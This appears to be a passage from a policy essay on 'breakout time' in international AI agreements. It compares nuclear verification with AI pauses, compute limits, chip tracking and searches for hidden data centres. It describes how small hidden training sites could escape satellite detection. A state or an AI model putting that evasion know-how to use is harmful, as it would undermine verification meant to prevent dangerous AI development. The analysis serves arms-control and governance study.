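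Some people in the industry expect a different kind of warning time. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports on an August 2026 letter on cyber defence, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, which predicted more AI-assisted attacks within months but also described a "defenders' window", in which whoever has the best model finds flaws first and can get them fixed. The cryptography discoveries fit this well, because the companies alerted the US government and a migration is under way. But defenders got that time because the discoverers chose to tell them. A state that had just broken an agreement would keep its discoveries secret, and everyone else would learn of the weakness when it was used or when another lab found it.

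Laboratory work falls in between. It would delay a biological attack, but nobody can say with confidence for how long. Other governments would benefit from the delay only if they already knew that the model existed, because otherwise they would have no reason to start looking. A government that had watched the training run could tell its intelligence services what to look for and might well use the extra months.

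## Proposals to set a breakout time for AI agreements

Knowing a rival's breakout time helps a government only if it can act before that time runs out. It has to detect the violation, establish that the activity really breaks the agreement, and then respond. An agreement gives useful warning only if

time to detect + time to establish + time to respond < breakout time

Heinonen's estimates for Iran took this form. He subtracted the weeks inspectors would need from the total and asked whether governments would have enough time left to act.

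### A standard from nuclear arms control

American officials applied this condition to missiles before anyone applied it to AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has in the past considered a treaty verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites a 1989 US government paper on START, the treaty with Moscow that cut long-range nuclear weapons. The paper treated collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. The Arms Control Association (2010) set the same test for START's successor, New START, saying that inspectors should find a significant violation "before security is jeopardized". New START expired in February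 2026. Russia had offered to keep to its limits for another year without verification, and the United States apparently never replied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

The words "militarily significant" made the standard easier to meet. Each side had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance, and the United States could tolerate small undetected violations. An AI agreement that prohibits a particular capability can tolerate fewer undetected violations, since a single hidden copy of a prohibited model has that capability.

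Baker applied the standard to AI in 2023. He argued that states must be able to catch violators "quickly and reliably". Otherwise, a state has less to fear from cheating and more reason to cheat first in case others do, and other states are less likely to stop a violation. His nuclear example is the IAEA's inspection intervals. Critics he mentions think these are out of date because modern plants enrich uranium much faster than plants did when the agency set the intervals. Fixed inspection intervals in an AI agreement would probably become outdated sooner.

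Baker also describes a rule that would shorten the middle step. The IAEA can report a state to the Security Council if it can't verify that the state is complying, without proving that the state is building a bomb, although in practice it tends to wait for clear evidence. An AI agreement could likewise treat refusing to admit inspectors, or failing to produce the records of a training run, as a violation in itself. But the nuclear rules barely cover the last step. The Nonproliferation Treaty sets no penalties, so other governments have to decide how to respond each time.

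### A run caught midway and a run caught too late

Suppose a government secretly starts a prohibited training run that will take six months on the chips it has. Another government notices unexplained power use after six weeks. It needs a month to establish what the chips are doing and two more months to make the violator stop. The run ends after four and a half months, before the model is finished.

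The table compares this with two worse cases. In the middle column, the parties spend 113 days arguing about the evidence, which is how long METR took to publish its disagreement with Anthropic about automated research. In the last column, nobody notices the run until two weeks after it ends.

| Months | Caught midway, quick finding | Caught midway, disputed finding | Caught after copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
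| To detect | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| To establish | 1 | 3.7 | 1 |
| To respond | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4.5 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| Against a six-month breakout time | 1.5 to spare | 1.2 too late | 3.5 too late |

The dispute in the middle column is as harmful as poor detection would be. The violation is known after six weeks, but the model is finished before anyone acts.

In the last column, detection alone takes longer than the breakout time, so improving the other two steps would not help. By the time a violation is detected, there may also be copies in several places, and verification provides what Daley calls information rather than a warning. He wants chips to produce tamper-evident records during a run, and penalties that increase in steps, such as tighter inspection or the loss of market access.

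Even the case in the first column is only a partial success. When the run stops, the violator has a snapshot of a model that is three-quarters trained. Unless it deletes every copy, which nobody can verify, it can finish training in six more weeks on the same chips, so its breakout time has fallen from six months to six weeks. To restore the original six months, the other governments would have to take away three-quarters of its chips. By contrast, if Iran had been stopped partway through a dash, inspectors could have weighed the partly enriched uranium and shipped it out of the country.

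### MIRI's definition and its warning about existing models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, believes the present course of AI development is likely to end in human extinction and wants governments to build the means to halt that development. In its 2025 research agenda, Barnett and Scher define breakout time as how long an actor would take to do a particular prohibited AI activity. They discuss it under compute, so their main examples are secret chip production and secret data centres. They ask, for instance, how long China or North Korea would need to produce a chip in the class of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023.

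The time needed to acquire computing hardware is separate from the time needed to train a model, and one may follow the other. A state with no advanced chips has to make or smuggle them, build somewhere to run them, and then train a model, which could take many years. A state that already has a large data centre only has to do the training. The United States and China both have such data centres, so for them the training time matters most.

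Barnett and Scher write that for rival powers to hold each other back by threatening sabotage, each country has to detect and respond to dangerous development faster than any other country can break out. Governments could make this easier by seeing more of each other's projects or by lengthening the breakout time. To lengthen it, Barnett and Scher suggest dismantling data centres and chip factories, and cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries destroyed existing warships.

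Removing hardware may not be enough. Barnett and Scher warn that if existing models can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even for a country with little compute, and governments might have to delete those models and go back to weaker ones. They add that verifying the deletion "appears difficult", which understates the problem if, as argued above, nobody can show that no copy remains. They also leave open how long a breakout time needs to be.

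Their agenda also identifies an awkward choice about security. Strong protection of weights keeps terrorists and other states from stealing a model, which lengthens their breakout times. It also makes the project harder for rival governments to watch, so they would take longer to detect a violation. The sabotage scenario needs security good enough to stop thieves but weak enough to let rival states see in. A company or government seems unlikely to design for that on purpose, and an agreement that gave inspectors formal access would be a better way to combine protection from theft with visibility to rivals.

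### Choosing the time first, as with Iran

The Iran negotiators picked a breakout time and then looked for limits that would produce it. Some supporters of an AI pause want to do the same, rather than freeze development wherever it happens to be. They want limits under which a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from the strongest permitted model to a gravely dangerous one, meaning an AI that can improve itself without human help or one that enables a biological attack.

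They want so much more than Iran's one year because the estimate could be badly wrong. Governments still have time to react if negotiators aim for three years and get one, but probably not if they aim for one year and get four months.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a violator's chips would need N months to do the work with today's methods, but the compute required keeps falling at its past rate, halving every eight months. If the violator can use each improvement as it appears, the actual time in months is

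ln(1 + kN) / k, where k = ln 2 / 8 ≈ 0.087

A nominal breakout time of three years then shrinks to about 16 months, two years to 13 months, and one year to about eight months. To get an actual breakout time of one year, negotiators would have to aim for about 21 months, close to the lower end of what these supporters ask for. A ban on research into better training methods would slow the improvement, but AI that helps with the research could speed it up, and then even two years might be too little.

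Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes at low purity, as the separative work figures for Iran showed, so a state that seems two-thirds of the way there by purity is nearly finished. Some arguments for a long breakout time instead treat progress towards a bomb as steady, because each pound of enriched uranium takes the same work, and contrast it with AI progress, which they expect to speed up as models improve. The uranium half of this contrast is misleading, because the work is the same only for batches of the same purity.

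This makes the Iran deal a better precedent than the contrast suggests. The last steps of uranium enrichment are also the quickest, so the deal's negotiators set a very low ceiling on enrichment. But they could calculate exactly how much faster the last steps would be, which nobody can do for AI.

Supporters of this approach would also delete the strongest models, so that any breakout would have to start from weaker ones. In September 2026, that would have meant deleting at least GPT-6 and Claude Mythos and Fable 5.1. Supporters accept that deletion can't set anyone back further than the best open-weight model. Since November, that has been Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matches Fable 5.1 on one general index. By that measure, deleting Fable 5.1 would now do little to lengthen breakout time.

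The agreement would then have to rely mainly on limiting chips. Negotiators could allow a stronger model in exchange for fewer chips, as the Iran negotiators traded centrifuges against uranium gas. The limits would also have to change with events. If someone leaked a much more efficient training method, the parties would withdraw their best permitted model and return to the one before. If someone published a powerful model, they would cut the number of chips that anyone could hold. Both steps are sensible, but each would require governments to give up something valuable because of someone else's actions, possibly at short notice.

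### Training limits, chip tracking and a visible dash

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them limit compute. The strictest is a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23, and would monitor runs above 10^22 and clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. Of the other three, one would ban runs above 10^25 and two would ban runs above 10^27.

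A limit on the size of a run creates no delay by itself. Colossus 2, the million-H100 data centre described earlier, could perform 10^24 operations in less than two hours. The delay has to come from control of the chips. The MIRI draft calls for gathering chips into monitored facilities, tracking new ones from the factory, and searching for any that the parties had not declared. If inspectors can't be sure what some chips are doing, the draft would require those chips to be switched off, with continued checks that they stay off.

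Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough to prevent violations inside the monitored facilities, because in the worst case an operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point. That is convincing if a company is trying to cheat its own government, but less convincing if the violator is a government, which could expel the inspectors and turn the power back on. Other countries would detect and establish the violation almost immediately, but a site of that size could perform 10^26 operations in three to eight days, leaving only days to respond. The one-year limit made a dash at declared sites slow for Iran, but a country with large data centres could do it very fast. The parties could slow such a dash only by removing chips or disabling them in a way that takes months to undo.

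### Hidden sites

The other route is a secret data centre, the counterpart of Iran's sneak-out. Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the compute limit at which a policy stops working, and conclude that the search for hidden sites fails first as the compute limit is lowered.

Their estimate of what satellites can find is based mainly on cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the equipment looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

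The table also shows how long each site would take to perform two amounts of training, again assuming that a run gets 15 to 35 percent of each chip's peak speed.

| Hidden site | How hard it is to find | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 H100s | Difficult to conceal, but not impossible | 8–19 hours | 5–11 weeks |
| 10,000 H100s | Satellites mostly find it unless the owner conceals it | 3–8 days | 11–25 months |
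| 1,000 H100s | Looks like an ordinary commercial building | 5–11 weeks | 9–21 years |
| 100 H100s | Fits in a container | 11–25 months | 90–210 years |

If the dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train, the sites that are hard to find are also slow, and an agreement has a good chance of meeting the timing condition. If it takes only 10^24, a building that nobody would notice can finish the training in less than three months. The number of operations required therefore matters more to the search than satellite quality.

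That number falls as methods improve. If it keeps halving every eight months, it drops tenfold in about 27 months. A 10,000-chip site could then do what takes 100,000 chips today, and after about four and a half years 1,000 chips would be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten add that chips are getting faster, and that training methods that need less communication between chips would let a violator spread a run over several small sites or use consumer hardware. If a pause lasted several years, the search methods used at its start would probably become inadequate before it ended.

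The number of unaccounted-for chips also limits what a violator could hide. Of about 20.2 million leading AI chips produced worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest is traceable too, and guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, this hidden stock could not easily grow, and they would have to search for it only once. Barnett and Scher make a similar argument for starting to track chips well before any agreement exists.

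The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. A larger gap is that *How to Catch a GPU* covers only the first part of the timing condition, up to the point when inspectors find the violation. It doesn't address what governments should do next or how long that would take.

### A breakout time that shrinks during a pause

Gan, an economist, asks what happens to the breakout time while all parties comply with an agreement. Gan starts from Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, would pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and would resume in 2040.

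The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop trying to make their AI more capable, but their data centres keep growing, with compute doubling every six months. Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles every year. If the follower secretly resumes work, its breakout time is how long it takes to reach the level at which the leader stopped. The Iranian measure instead ended at a fixed amount of uranium.

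The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning what it learns from work the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the time to catch up would be

ln(1 + δG / a) / δ

where G is the gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, provided that diffusion supplies about four-fifths of its progress at first.

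After a year of compliance by both sides, the gap is the same but the follower's research speed has doubled, and the simple formula gives about 8.2 months. After two years the speed has doubled again and the formula gives 5.1 months. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up while the follower catches up, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months.

A response standard that works on the first day of the pause therefore fails later. If the follower starts cheating a year into the pause and inspectors catch it ten months after that, they have met a one-year standard, but the follower passed the leader more than a month before they caught it.

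Gan then asks when the agreement stops being worth its cost. Each government values mutual compliance at 2.5, a breakout that the other side fails to answer at 3.2, and an open race at 1.0. If the other side catches a cheater in time, the race follows. Neither side therefore gains by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. Reaching that chance with a shorter catch-up time takes more monitoring, which costs more. Neither government will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding the race. At Gan's assumed price, that buys enough monitoring for one discovery every 18 months on average, which gives a 32 percent chance only if the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9.

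Gan presents the calibration as illustrative, and the date moves a good deal when the inputs change.

| Change to the model | Last month in which the agreement holds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Governments need two months to respond instead of none | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
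| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never holds |

The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and no evidence supports the numbers used for how much governments value survival or control. The calculation represents the leader's temptation to cheat with a fixed 12-month window. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the date can be as early as month 12.4.

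The 32 percent is also a low standard. It makes cheating unprofitable on average for a government that weighs the odds calmly, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. According to Baker, the IAEA aims for a 90 percent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material. A 90 percent chance would require a catch-up time of about 41 months at the assumed price, by Gan's formula. With a catch-up time of 12 months, monitoring would have to cost about 70 percent less to reach the same chance.

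Another questionable assumption is that being overtaken is a disaster. In the calibration, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause after the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced AI first, because its research is much faster. The dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

In the model, the other country responds by restarting its own programme. This may restore the balance between rivals, but it doesn't stop the prohibited AI. For people who fear the technology itself, as MIRI does, a second dangerous project makes matters worse. The danger of restarting also weakens the threat to do so in Gan's model. With the catastrophe risks of the underlying scenario, the threat isn't credible for the first six months of the pause, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

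The most reliable result is that the catch-up time shrinks. In Gan's equations it shrinks because research capacity grows, so it would stop shrinking if the parties froze their chips as well as their models and nobody found better methods. The Iran deal limited centrifuges, so its breakout time was due to fall only once those limits loosened. Under an AI pause that left data centres free to grow, the catch-up time would fall from the first day.

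### Forecasts and the compute proxy

All of these proposals depend on predicting AI progress, which is much harder than predicting enrichment. Gan quotes forecasts for the time from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The median estimates range from 9 to 18 months, but the 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. By comparison, estimates of Iran's breakout time under the deal differed by a few months.

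A breakout standard needs only the shortest plausible time from the forecast, though. Governments can set limits based on that time and loosen them if progress turns out to be slower. Agreeing on the shortest plausible time is harder. The six powers that negotiated with Iran got similar answers from separate models because the physics was the same. American and Chinese experts have no equivalent to the separative work formula for AI, and each side would have reasons to prefer an estimate that favoured it.

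The JCPOA suggests a way around this, because its text set limits but no breakout time. The parties to an AI agreement could negotiate over chips, training runs and the speed of inspections, while each government judged privately how many months a breakout would take under those limits.

Baker thought any compute threshold should change over time, because better methods keep reducing the compute that a capability needs. Daley accepts training compute as a near-term warning sign because a large run is a visible industrial event, but he doesn't expect it to work permanently. A violator could also split a run among several firms or countries so that no single part crosses the limit.

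Revising the limits is technically simple but politically hard. To hold breakout time constant while the compute required halves every eight months, negotiators would have to cut the permitted compute to an eighth of its original level in two years. The Iran deal instead promised looser limits later, which gave Iran a reason to wait. If an AI agreement's limits kept tightening, the parties would have less and less reason to stay unless they got something in return, such as shared access to the permitted models.

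### Monitoring that both sides would accept

Daley imagines a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would have to declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. Each side would have warning of what the other was training and would be less likely to panic. Daley acknowledges that a country expecting a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

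Even this would require intrusive monitoring. To check that a run was as large as declared, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. A rival would learn from the same data how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, and which sites do military work. Governments would therefore restrict what inspectors see. This would leave more doubt about compliance, so opponents of the agreement would demand more access. Daley expects better AI to speed up this cycle by extracting more secrets from the same records.

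He compares this with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. The time to detect and establish an AI violation would depend on similar bargaining as well as on technology. Gan's model leaves this problem out because its monitoring cost covers resources but not the risk of exposing secrets. Governments that included that risk would have a higher monitoring cost, and doubling the cost in the model is enough to rule out an agreement.

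Daley's main technical proposal is to let the inspected country check what the monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. Such a system would still leak some information, and he admits that nobody has shown it would work against a hostile state. He also wants laboratories, chip makers and government agencies on both sides to test candidate systems before negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for nuclear test monitoring, but it took two decades. AI tests would need short cycles, and could begin as separate national exercises that measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how soon it gives warning.
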